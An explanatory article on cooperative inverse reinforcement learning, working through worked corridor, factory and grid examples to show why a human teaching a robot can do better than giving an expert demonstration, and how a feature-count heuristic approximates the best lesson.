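# How a human's teaching strategy affects what a robot learns about rewards in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

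## What does the robot have to learn, and how does it learn from a human's actions?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working on the same task when only the person knows what a good result is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what people actually want. People are bad at writing down what they want as an objective. In the paper's example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again. In CIRL, the robot instead starts out uncertain about the reward and learns about it by watching what the person does. It receives the same reward as the person, so it does better the more it learns about that reward.

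How much the robot learns about the reward depends on how the person chooses actions. Someone who simply does the task well gives the robot different evidence from someone who picks actions to teach it, and a robot that mistakes one for the other may draw the wrong conclusion. Comparing these strategies requires some formal definitions, starting with what the robot is trying to learn.

### Steering a robot around a grid

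Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple navigation task on a grid. Some places on the grid are worth being in and others are worth avoiding, but only a simulated person knows which. The person first steers the robot around the grid, starting from the middle, while the robot observes. Then the robot starts again from a random cell and has to choose the moves itself.

A *state* is a situation the world can be in, which here is the cell the robot occupies. An *action* is a choice available in a state. Here the robot can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The *reward function* gives each state a number, and a good policy collects a large total reward. Many models also use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards.

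A reward function that could take any shape at all would be hopeless to learn from one short walk, so most of this work assumes a linear one. A *feature* is a measurable property of a state, such as closeness to a given point. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature, then

R(s) = θ · φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

The weights θ are the *reward parameters*. In the grid task, both players know where the points are, so they agree on the features and the robot has to learn only θ.

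A smaller version makes the arithmetic easy. Take a corridor of five cells with landmark A at the left end and landmark B at the right end. The first feature is 1 at A, 0.5 in the cell next to A, and 0 elsewhere; the second does the same for B. The person likes both places but prefers B, with θ = (0.6, 0.9). They start in the middle cell and have six moves. Here are three things they might do:

| Path | Total closeness to A | Total closeness to B | Reward |
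|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there | 0 | 5.5 | 4.95 |
| Go to A and stay there | 5.5 | 0 | 3.30 |
| Visit A, then walk to B | 2 | 1.5 | 2.55 |

The two middle columns are each path's *feature counts*, the totals of each feature along the path. A path's reward is the sum of each count times its weight in θ, so the counts are all we need to know about a path to compute its reward. For the last row, the reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.55.

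Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever θ is. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng used linear rewards of this kind to build a method for learning from an expert. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why a robot that matches the demonstrator's feature counts does as well as the demonstrator, even if it never learns what the demonstrator wanted.

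That works as long as the robot faces the same situation, but not when it starts somewhere else. A walk from the middle of the map to B contains no instructions for a robot in the opposite corner. To choose its own route from there, the robot needs to know what the places are worth.

### Inference from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell were the first in machine learning to study the problem, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

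Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded to that difficulty by giving up on a single answer. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, which this literature calls a *belief*, and revises it by Bayes' rule. For a trajectory τ,

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ) × P(θ).

The last term is the prior, the robot's belief before it has seen anything. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable this trajectory would be if the person's reward parameters were θ. The trajectory alone is only a list of cells, so to compute the likelihood the robot needs a model of how people act on what they want. Everything the robot concludes about θ depends on this assumption about the human, which is why the human's strategy matters so much later on.

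The simplest assumption is that the person always takes the best path. Suppose the robot in the corridor sees the person go to B and stay there. The likelihood is then 1 for every θ that makes this the best path and 0 for every other θ. The path is best whenever B's weight is positive and larger than A's. If the robot began with a uniform prior, with each weight between −1 and 1, three eighths of the possible values remain possible after this observation. The robot has learned little beyond which place is best. The remaining values include the true θ = (0.6, 0.9), but also (−1, 0.9), for a person who strongly dislikes A, and (0, 0.1), for someone who is indifferent to A and barely cares about B.

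More data helps only up to a point. Multiplying θ by any positive number leaves the best path unchanged, so an optimal demonstrator can never reveal the overall scale. If the person wants nothing, θ = (0, 0) and every path is optimal, so no demonstration can rule this θ out. Rewards in general are even more ambiguous. For any function Φ of the state, adding the current value of Φ minus the expected discounted value of Φ at the next state to each action's reward leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. The additions cancel along any trajectory except at its ends. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves this for a demonstrator who chooses with some randomness. The note also restates the converse from earlier work, which is that two rewards can produce the same behaviour in a given environment only if they differ in this way. Unlimited demonstrations would not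 remove this ambiguity, but assumptions about the form of the reward can, and assuming a linear reward in a few known features is a strong one. In the grid task, then, most of the difficulty arises because the robot sees only one short trajectory, which may visit only one of the places that matter.

This is a problem only because the robot has to do more than repeat what it saw. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the rewards that fit the observed behaviour the "feasible set", and stresses that these rewards all fit the behaviour in the old environment but can lead to quite different behaviour in a new one. For example, a person who loves A slightly less than B and a person who hates A both walk to B from the middle of the corridor. If they start next to A with little time left, the first goes to A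 and the second avoids it.

### Imperfect humans and the parameter λ

Real people don't take the best path every time, and a robot that assumed they did would have to treat any slip as impossible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model of human behaviour that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later gave to their robot. The idea is to assume as little as possible about the person beyond their feature counts. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, on the grounds that any other choice would build in preferences that nobody has observed. When the dynamics are deterministic, as they are in the corridor, that distribution has a simple form:

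P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(λ θ · φ(τ)).

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability falls exponentially as the reward drops. The number λ sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. If the three corridor paths are the only options and θ has its true value, each path has probability one third at λ = 0. The robot then learns nothing from the human's choice, because it expects the human to choose at random whatever θ is. At λ = 1 the probabilities are about 78, 15 and 7 per cent, in the order of the table. At λ = 5 the walk to B has a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, and as λ approaches infinity, the model becomes the perfectly optimal human of the previous section.

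The original 2008 formula has no λ and doesn't need one, because doubling every weight in θ has the same effect as doubling λ. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, notes more generally that it can be impossible to tell from observation whether the reward or the noise has been rescaled. A separate λ becomes useful once θ has a fixed range. In the grid task, each weight lies between −1 and 1, so λ can express how reliable the person is while θ expresses what they want.

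Suppose the robot thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. One is the true θ = (0.6, 0.9), and the other is θ = (−0.6, 0.9), under which A is a place to avoid. The person goes straight to B. If λ is infinite, this path is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the robot's beliefs don't change. If λ = 1, the path has a probability of 78 per cent under the true θ, as above, and 99 per cent under the false one, because someone who dislikes A is even less likely to go there by accident. The robot's belief in the false hypothesis therefore rises to 56 per cent, even though the person acted perfectly.

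In practice a program often looks for the single θ under which the demonstration is most probable, instead of carrying a whole distribution. Maximum-entropy IRL has a convenient rule for this. The direction in which to adjust θ is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the model currently expects. Starting from θ = (0, 0) in the three-path corridor, the model expects counts of 2.5 for A and about 2.3 for B, and the demonstration has 0 and 5.5. So the first adjustment raises the weight on B and pushes the weight on A below zero. The adjustments end when the expected counts match the demonstrated ones. (In this example they would never quite end, since only an infinitely large θ puts all the probability on one path. The bounded range of θ puts a stop to it.)

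A close relative of this model applies the same exponential to single actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* person picks better actions more often, with

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The rationality coefficient β plays the part that λ plays for whole paths: at zero the person acts at random, and a high value means near-perfect choices. Ramachandran and Amir used this form in their Bayesian method, and it remains the standard choice, as in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Readers who go to the papers should check which way round the coefficient runs, because some, Lazzati and Metelli among them, divide by it, so that a large value means a noisy person.

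The path version and the action version can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Their maximum-entropy model, the path version, gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. They also compared the models on GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with 7,403 trips held back for testing. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model covered 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver took, against 77.3 per cent for the action model. The difference is small but statistically significant. Both models share a much bigger assumption, that the driver is trying to get somewhere and isn't trying to communicate anything.

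Ramachandran and Amir state that assumption explicitly. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy, which does not change in response to what has happened so far. Because the policy is fixed, they can treat each action as independent evidence and multiply the actions' probabilities. A teacher would break both conditions, for instance by making a detour to show the robot something and then not showing it again.

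### The game

In IRL as described so far, the robot observes passively and the human acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to using it for value alignment. First, a robot that infers from a person's morning routine that coffee is rewarding could adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to get coffee. This is easy to fix. Second, just making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is an inefficient way to teach it the task. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain things or show where the spare supplies are, but standard IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

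Their alternative is a game for two players, the human **H** and the robot **R**. A CIRL game consists of

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
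- a discount factor.

The game begins with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose actions, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected reward.

Nothing in this definition separately rewards the human for teaching or the robot for learning. They do so because of the shared reward, when it helps them earn it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) but can't tell the robot which. Both players score 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. If the human cooks without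 considering the robot, taking bread first is consistent with either recipe, but taking a tomato shows that the human wants soup.

The grid task is an example of the *apprenticeship* version of the game, a narrower class with two phases. In the learning phase the human and the robot take turns, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. In the grid experiment, the learning phase takes up the first half of the available time, and the robot only watches during it. The human still cares about the second half because any reward the robot earns then is also the human's reward.

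### The belief is enough, and in deployment so is its average

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends on the game's history only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot's policy therefore doesn't need to use any other details of what happened earlier.

Both players see every state and every action. The only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. If two histories lead to the same cell and the same belief, nothing afterwards depends on which one occurred, so the robot doesn't need to remember the details. General two-player problems with partial information are much harder because each player has to reason about what the other may have seen. Here a single imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players see and gives each a rule to follow, can plan for the pair. The hidden part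 of the coordinator's problem is only the world state and θ, but solving it still takes a lot of computation because the human's rule has to specify an action for every possible θ.

Because the human has seen all the evidence the robot has, the human can track the robot's belief and predict how an action will change it. However, the belief is only as good as the robot's model of the human. The theorem assumes that the two players agree on their policies before the human sees θ. If the robot is wrong about the human's policy, it will still form a belief, but it will draw incorrect conclusions about θ from the human's actions.

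The other result is that, in the deployment phase, the robot should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a small factory, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose the robot has learned from the human's behaviour that θ is below 1/3, with all such values equally likely. It can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Ninety staples are worth between 60 and 90 depending on θ, and 75 on average, which is also their value at the mean, θ = 1/6. The average value likewise equals the value at the mean for 90 paperclips, which are worth 15, and for 50 of each, which are worth 50. The robot can therefore treat θ as 1/6 and make staples.

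The robot can plan using only the average θ under its belief because reward is linear in θ and the robot learns nothing more during deployment. Any given policy has fixed expected feature counts, so its average reward over the belief equals the average θ multiplied by those counts. The policy that is best for the average θ is therefore best on average. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved this for single-agent IRL, in terms of the mean reward function. The argument would fail if the robot could still ask questions or watch the human during deployment, because some policies would then earn reward by gathering information, and the mean doesn't reflect how uncertain the robot is. It also fails for a designer who cares more about bad outcomes than average ones.

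Acting on the mean of its belief is the best the robot can do with that belief, but the result can still be bad. The robot that assumed perfect optimality and saw the person walk to B now has a mean estimate of about −0.22 for A and 0.56 for B. The walk only ruled out the values of θ that put A above B, and the remaining values for A happen to average below zero, even though nothing in the walk suggested that A was bad. If the robot is then at A with two moves to make, it walks towards the middle and collects 0.3 of true reward, when standing still would have collected 1.2. The difference of 0.9 is the robot's *regret*, the reward it loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ.

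The prior also affects this. Lazzati and Metelli, who also plan with an average reward, point out that a uniform prior over rewards does not make all behaviours equally likely. In the corridor, before anyone has moved, it makes "go to A" and "go to B" each the best plan with probability three eighths, and "stay in the middle" with probability one quarter. The experiment also differs somewhat from the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot computes a single estimate by maximum-entropy IRL and acts on that, and this estimate may differ from the mean of a full belief.

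### IRL as a reply to an expert

A *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. We can use this concept to describe inverse reinforcement learning as part of the cooperative game.

Suppose the human gives an *expert demonstration*, choosing the actions that earn them the most reward during the learning phase and ignoring the effect on the robot's belief. A skilled person would act this way if the robot did not exist. The human's policy is then a known rule linking θ to actions, so the robot can use it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule and infer a belief about θ from the actions it sees, which is IRL. By the result above, the robot should plan for the mean of that belief during deployment. IRL followed by planning is therefore the robot's best response to an expert demonstrator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise interpret noisy versions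 of IRL as best responses to an expert who has occasional lapses.

So IRL is the right method for a robot to use when the person teaching it gives expert demonstrations. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some apprenticeship games, a person who wants the robot to do well would teach it differently, because an expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that runs IRL.

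## Why can an expert demonstration be a poor lesson?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof is a counterexample, a game in which a person does better by departing from expert behaviour. It uses the small factory, where each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. This time the human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. Everything either of them makes counts towards the shared reward. Before the human moves, the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

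### What the robot learns from an expert

An expert ignores the robot and makes whichever pair of items is worth most. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is. So an expert makes two staples if θ is below one half and two paperclips if θ is above it. If θ is exactly one half, all three options tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the expert makes one of each.

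A robot that expects an expert can use this rule to infer θ from what the human makes. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below one half and acts on the mean of those values, 1/4. At θ = 1/4, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 of each item are worth only 50 in total, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it acts on a mean of 3/4 and makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly one half and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, because 90 of either item would be worth 45.

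These are the robot's best replies to an expert, but they serve some people badly. A robot that knew θ would make 90 staples only if 90(1 − θ) were more than 50, that is, if θ were below 4/9. Between 4/9 and 5/9 it would make 50 of each, because 100 items that the human values about equally are worth more than 90 of the kind they slightly prefer. But an expert with θ = 0.49 makes two staples every time, just as one with θ = 0 does, so the robot couldn't tell them apart by watching for longer.

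This is how the three options turn out for a human with θ = 0.49:

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 1/4 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 1/2 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 3/4 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

An expert would make two staples. By making one paperclip and one staple instead, the human loses 0.02 in reward on their own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's. Russell's (2019) lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, give the total for both turns in dollars, which is $51.00 when the human teaches and $46.92 when the human acts as an expert.

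The robot still assumes that it is watching an expert, so it wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. But this estimate is close enough to the true value for the robot to make the right batch.

### When the lesson is worth its cost

The human can predict the robot's reply to each option, so they are really choosing between three final totals. As Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out, these are 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. The middle option is worth 51 whatever θ is. Ninety-two staples are worth 92(1 − θ), so the human is indifferent between the first two when

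92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The mirror-image equation, 92θ = 51, gives the other threshold, θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The human's best response is therefore to make two staples when θ is below 41/92, one staple and one paperclip when it is between the thresholds, and two paperclips when it is above 51/92. The teacher makes one of each over about 11 per cent of the range of θ, while an expert would do so at only a single value.

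The lower threshold, 0.446, is slightly above 4/9, or about 0.444, the point at which a fully informed robot would switch to the mixed batch. A human with θ = 0.445 would prefer the robot to make 50 of each, but only by 0.05. Asking for it would reduce the human's reward on their own turn by 0.11. Because that loss is larger than the gain, they make two staples and accept the slightly worse batch from the robot.

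The robot's old replies are still the best ones after the human changes their rule. If the robot knows the new rule and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. Making 90 staples is then worth about 70 to it, against 50 for the mixed batch. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of one half, so it still makes 50 of each. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's, and the pair is an equilibrium.

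More than one pair of policies can be stable. Imagine a robot that takes two paperclips as a request for staples and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human who wants staples should then make two paperclips, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone. But the pair does worse than it would if the robot read each item as a request for more of the same, because the human keeps making the less valuable items. Hadfield-Menell proves more generally that two policies can be best responses to each other while some other pair earns more.

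### What the theorem says and how much it proves

Write πᴱ for the expert's policy and br for a best response. The robot's best response to an expert, br(πᴱ), is to run IRL and act on the mean. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is that there exist apprenticeship games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

In some games, the human's best response to an IRL robot differs from expert behaviour. The factory example is enough to prove this.

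The theorem doesn't say how often such games arise or how much teaching gains in them. In the factory it gains little on average. For about 89 per cent of the possible values of θ, the expert's choice is also the teacher's choice. Where the two differ, the gain climbs from nothing at the thresholds to almost 5 near one half. Averaged over the uniform prior, an expert and an IRL robot earn 69.00 together, and the teaching pair earns about 69.27. (A robot that knew θ from the start would bring the total to only 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly everything that the robot's ignorance costs.)

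The size of the gain depends on the numbers in the example. If the robot could make 65 of each instead of 50, it would still respond to two staples by making 90, but the human would want the mixed batch for any θ between about 0.28 and 0.72. The average gain would be about 4.35, or 6 per cent of the total. It would be easy to invent other games where the gain is even larger, or zero.

The result holds even if the robot expects the human to make mistakes. This matters because an expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly one half, which has probability zero under the robot's prior, so the lesson relies on a choice that the robot should never expect to see. Suppose instead that the robot expects a Boltzmann-rational human with a rationality coefficient of 1, who makes all three choices fairly often. After two staples, its mean estimate of θ is about 0.35 instead of 0.25, which is still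 low enough for it to make 90 staples. After one of each, the estimate is one half, by symmetry. The robot gives the same three replies as before, so a human with θ = 0.49 still earns 46.92 by making two staples and 51 by making one of each.

Some evidence suggests that optimal behaviour is often a poor source of information about the reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that there are decision problems of any size in which a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some less rational behaviour reveals it completely. The researchers also generated 20 small random problems, with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, and simulated people with eight kinds of bias, such as short-sightedness and over-optimism. With enough data, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that let the robot infer the reward better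 than it could from a perfectly rational person.

Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever they preferred, so watching them gave the robot only 0.004 units of information, out of the 1.39 needed to identify their preferences with certainty. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead gave it 0.696, because those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake and the others merged. As in the factory example, the robot can't infer a person's preferences from an action that is best under several different sets of preferences.

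However, these results are only indirect evidence that teaching is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues' simulated people aren't trying to teach, and the robot benefits from their biases only because it models those biases correctly. The experiments also measure what the robot learns without subtracting the reward the person loses by acting suboptimally. Both count in a CIRL game, so a very informative action can still be a mistake if it loses too much reward.

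Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning". This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that such users can have a reason to do so. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people act on that reason.

### Does the result depend on unequal abilities?

The human in the factory makes two items and the robot makes up to 100. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether this difference explained the result, and what would happen if the two players had the same abilities.

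The reviewer's suspicion is correct in the factory. If the robot has only the human's three options, then at θ = 0.49 a human who makes two staples gets two more from the robot, for a total of 4 × 0.51 = 2.04. A human who makes one of each gets one more of each, for a total of 2.00. The human no longer has an incentive to teach, at this or any other θ. The robot still can't distinguish θ = 0.49 from θ = 0, but it no longer needs to, because two staples are the right choice for both.

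The same reasoning applies to other games in which the robot faces exactly the same situation and options as the human, and nothing the human does changes them. The expert's demonstration is then the best plan for the robot. It is also the best plan for every θ that the robot still considers possible, and therefore for their mean, so an IRL robot loses nothing by acting on its estimate. Both players earn as much as possible in their position, so no other lesson could improve the result.

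The human has an incentive to teach because the original robot is relatively better at mixed batches than the human is. The robot therefore has to distinguish more finely between values of θ than the human's own choice requires. Greater output alone would not create this incentive. A robot that made 90 staples, 45 of each or 90 paperclips would be 45 times as productive as the human, but a human with θ = 0.49 would still have no reason to teach it, since making one of each would lead to a total reward of 46 and making two staples to 46.92.

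The same situation can arise between players with equal abilities if the robot acts in a different state from the human. For example, the factory could have one machine with three buttons, which either player can press. On Monday there is only enough wire for two items, and the buttons produce two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. On Tuesday a new reel arrives, and the same buttons produce 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The human demonstrates on Monday and the robot works on Tuesday. Every number in the table above stays the same, even though the players are now identical.

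Changing the starting point can also have this effect. Suppose the same five-cell corridor has A at the left end and B at the right, and the person's weights are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B. The person starts in the middle and has six moves. The robot moves in the same way but will later start at A and have two moves. It assumes the person is a perfect expert.

If the person goes to B, they collect 4.95. The robot's mean estimate for A is then −0.22, so it walks away from A and collects only 0.40, for a total of 5.35. If the person goes to A instead, they collect 4.40. The robot then has a positive estimate for A, so it stays where it is and collects 1.60, for a total of 6.00. Going to A is therefore the better lesson, even though the person collects less by doing so. This is no longer true if the person cares much less about A. With the original weight of 0.6, the expert's walk to B gives a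 total of 5.25 and the walk to A gives 4.50.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a case where the problem is harder to overcome. A human and a robot with the same abilities take turns adding one block each to a stack of two. The human wants either an L, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a second shape, which needs both at the side. An expert who wants the second shape has to start at the side, while one who wants the L can start in either place, and the robot assumes they start at the side half the time.

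A block at the side therefore doubles the odds that the human wants the second shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a 20 per cent chance, its belief rises to only one third, and it puts its own block on top to finish the L. Starting on top would not help the human, because only the L needs a block there. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the second shape is below one third, nothing the human does on that turn will get that shape built. Assuming that the human is more rational doesn't help either, because placing the two blocks in either order is a perfectly rational way to build an L.

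In the factory, the human could teach a robot that wasn't expecting to be taught. Here the robot has to know how the human teaches. If people who wanted an L always started on top, and the robot knew this, it could identify the second shape as soon as someone placed a block at the side. People would lose nothing by following this convention, because the order doesn't affect the finished L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this "zero-cost pedagogy", whereas the lesson in the factory reduces the human's reward by 0.02.

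In the grid experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person and the robot again have equal abilities, because the person steers the same robot that later acts alone. The robot may then start from any cell, but teaching still reduced its regret. Finding the right lesson is harder on the grid than in the factory. The human in the factory makes a single choice from three options, so the equilibrium could be found by exhaustive search. On the grid, the person chooses among four directions at every step, so ten steps allow more than a million different demonstrations.

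## How can a teacher work out a more informative demonstration?

To compare a million demonstrations exactly, the person would have to predict what the robot will do after each one. They would run the robot's IRL on the path to estimate θ, use that estimate to plan the robot's moves from every cell where it might start, and add up the reward those moves would earn under the true θ. They would then add the reward they collected during the demonstration.

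Planning one move at a time would avoid listing every path, but the person would then have to track the robot's belief as well as its cell. If each of three weights can take 21 values between −1 and 1, θ has 9,261 possible values. The belief assigns a probability to each value, and any move can change all of these probabilities. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar obstacle to choosing the best set of demonstrations, since a brute-force search has to solve a new IRL problem for every candidate set.

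Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, for linear rewards, a person can score a demonstration by its feature counts instead of simulating the robot's inference for each path.

### Aiming for the right feature counts

The shortcut works because policies with equal expected feature counts earn equal reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also showed that policies with similar counts earn similar rewards, since the difference in reward is at most the length of the vector θ times the distance between the two policies' counts.

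This is why an IRL robot tries to match the counts it saw. A maximum-entropy robot stops adjusting its estimate of θ when the counts it expects equal the demonstrated ones. (This method is still in use, for example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).) A teacher can work backwards from this stopping point. Let φ_θ be the counts that the robot would expect, on average, from a person whose reward parameters are θ:

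φ_θ = Σ P(τ | θ) φ(τ), summed over all paths τ.

If the demonstration had exactly these counts, the robot would stop adjusting its estimate once it reached the true θ. Ziebart and colleagues point out that when moves have predictable results, the likelihood has no false peaks where the adjustments could get stuck. So φ_θ is a good target for a teacher.

In the three-path corridor with θ = (0.6, 0.9) and λ = 1, the paths have probabilities of 78, 15 and 7 per cent. Averaging their feature counts, weighted by these probabilities, gives φ_θ ≈ (0.96, 4.39). A larger map has too many paths to list, but Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm computes the average without listing them. It works backwards from the last step to find the probability of each action in each cell, then forwards from the start to find how many times the person is expected to visit each cell. Multiplying each cell's features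 by its expected visits and adding the results gives φ_θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' teacher picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

- φ(τ) is the list of feature counts along the path τ.
- θ is the true reward parameters, so φ(τ)·θ is the reward the person collects while demonstrating.
- φ_θ is the target, the counts that the robot would expect from θ.
- ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² is the squared distance from the target. To compute it, take the difference for each feature, square it, and add up the squares.
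- η is a number, zero or more, that sets how much reward the person will give up to get closer to the target.

With η = 0, the person gives an expert demonstration. As η grows, they care less about the reward they collect along the way and more about matching the target. They still have to search for the best path, but they only have to track the current cell and the counts so far, which are far simpler than a belief.

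In an invented example, a person has θ = (1, 0.9) and the target counts are (6, 4). One path goes to the better place and stays there, with counts of (10, 0). Another divides its time between the two places, with counts of (5, 4). The first path earns 10 and the second earns 5 + 3.6 = 8.6, so an expert takes the first. But the first path's squared distance from the target is 4² + 4² = 32, while the second's is 1² + 0² = 1. The scores are therefore 10 − 32η and 8.6 − η, which are equal when η = 1.4/31 ≈ 0.045. Above that value, the person visits both places.

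### Two peaks on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the effect with a map that has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the highest peak and stays there for the rest of the demonstration, so the robot learns little beyond where the highest reward is. The instructive demonstrator visits both peaks, and the robot infers a reward map much more like the true one.

The teacher takes the detour because the robot expects an imperfect person. Someone who likes both places will sometimes end up at the second-best one, so the target includes some time there. An expert who never goes there falls short of that target, and the robot treats the absence as evidence that the place is worth less than it is.

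However, two good places don't always justify a detour. In the three-path corridor, the squared distance from the target is about 2.2 for the expert's walk to B and 9.4 for visiting A and then B. The expert's walk also earns more reward, so the person should choose it whatever η is.

### Testing the rule on the factory

The factory is a useful test of the shortcut because its exact answer is known. Its features are the numbers of paperclips and staples, with weights θ and 1 − θ. In the exact answer, the person makes one of each when θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and otherwise makes two of the item they prefer.

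Suppose the robot expects a noisy human with λ = 1. If θ = 0.49, it expects the human to make about 0.99 paperclips and 1.01 staples on average. Making one of each nearly matches this average, and making two staples is a squared distance of about 1.95 from it. Making one of each earns the person only 0.02 less reward than making two staples, so they do it if η is more than about 0.01.

The results for other values of θ depend heavily on η:

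| η | The person makes one of each when θ is between |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.495 and 0.505 |
| 0.064 | 0.446 and 0.554 |
| 1 | 0.217 and 0.783 |

With η at about 0.064, the shortcut gives the exact best response for every θ. With η = 0.005, the person misses most of the worthwhile chances to teach. With η = 1, they teach far too often. At θ = 0.3, for example, they make one paperclip and one staple, which leads to a total reward of 51, while making two staples would have led to 64.4.

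The right η varies from problem to problem because it must reflect how much the robot's later work matters, which appears nowhere else in the formula. If the robot had only the human's three options, the human would have no reason to teach, and η should be zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose η before the game began by cross-validation, trying several values on sample problems and keeping the one that worked best. A person teaching a real robot would have to judge the trade-off some other way.

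The shortcut leads to teaching only when the robot allows for some imperfection in the human. If the robot expects a perfect expert, φ_θ is the expert's own counts, so an expert demonstration earns the most reward and also matches φ_θ exactly. A person with θ = 0.49 would then make two staples whatever the value of η, even though the exact best response is still to make one of each.

### Distance from the target and regret

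Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a demonstration's similarity to the target should be measured by the robot's regret, but that they use squared distance because regret takes a lot of computation. Abbeel and Ng's bound partly supports this choice, since a small distance guarantees a small loss of reward. But the loss can also be small when the distance is large. In the invented example, counts of (8.7, 1) are worth 9.6, the same as the target counts of (6, 4), yet the squared distance between them is about 16.3.

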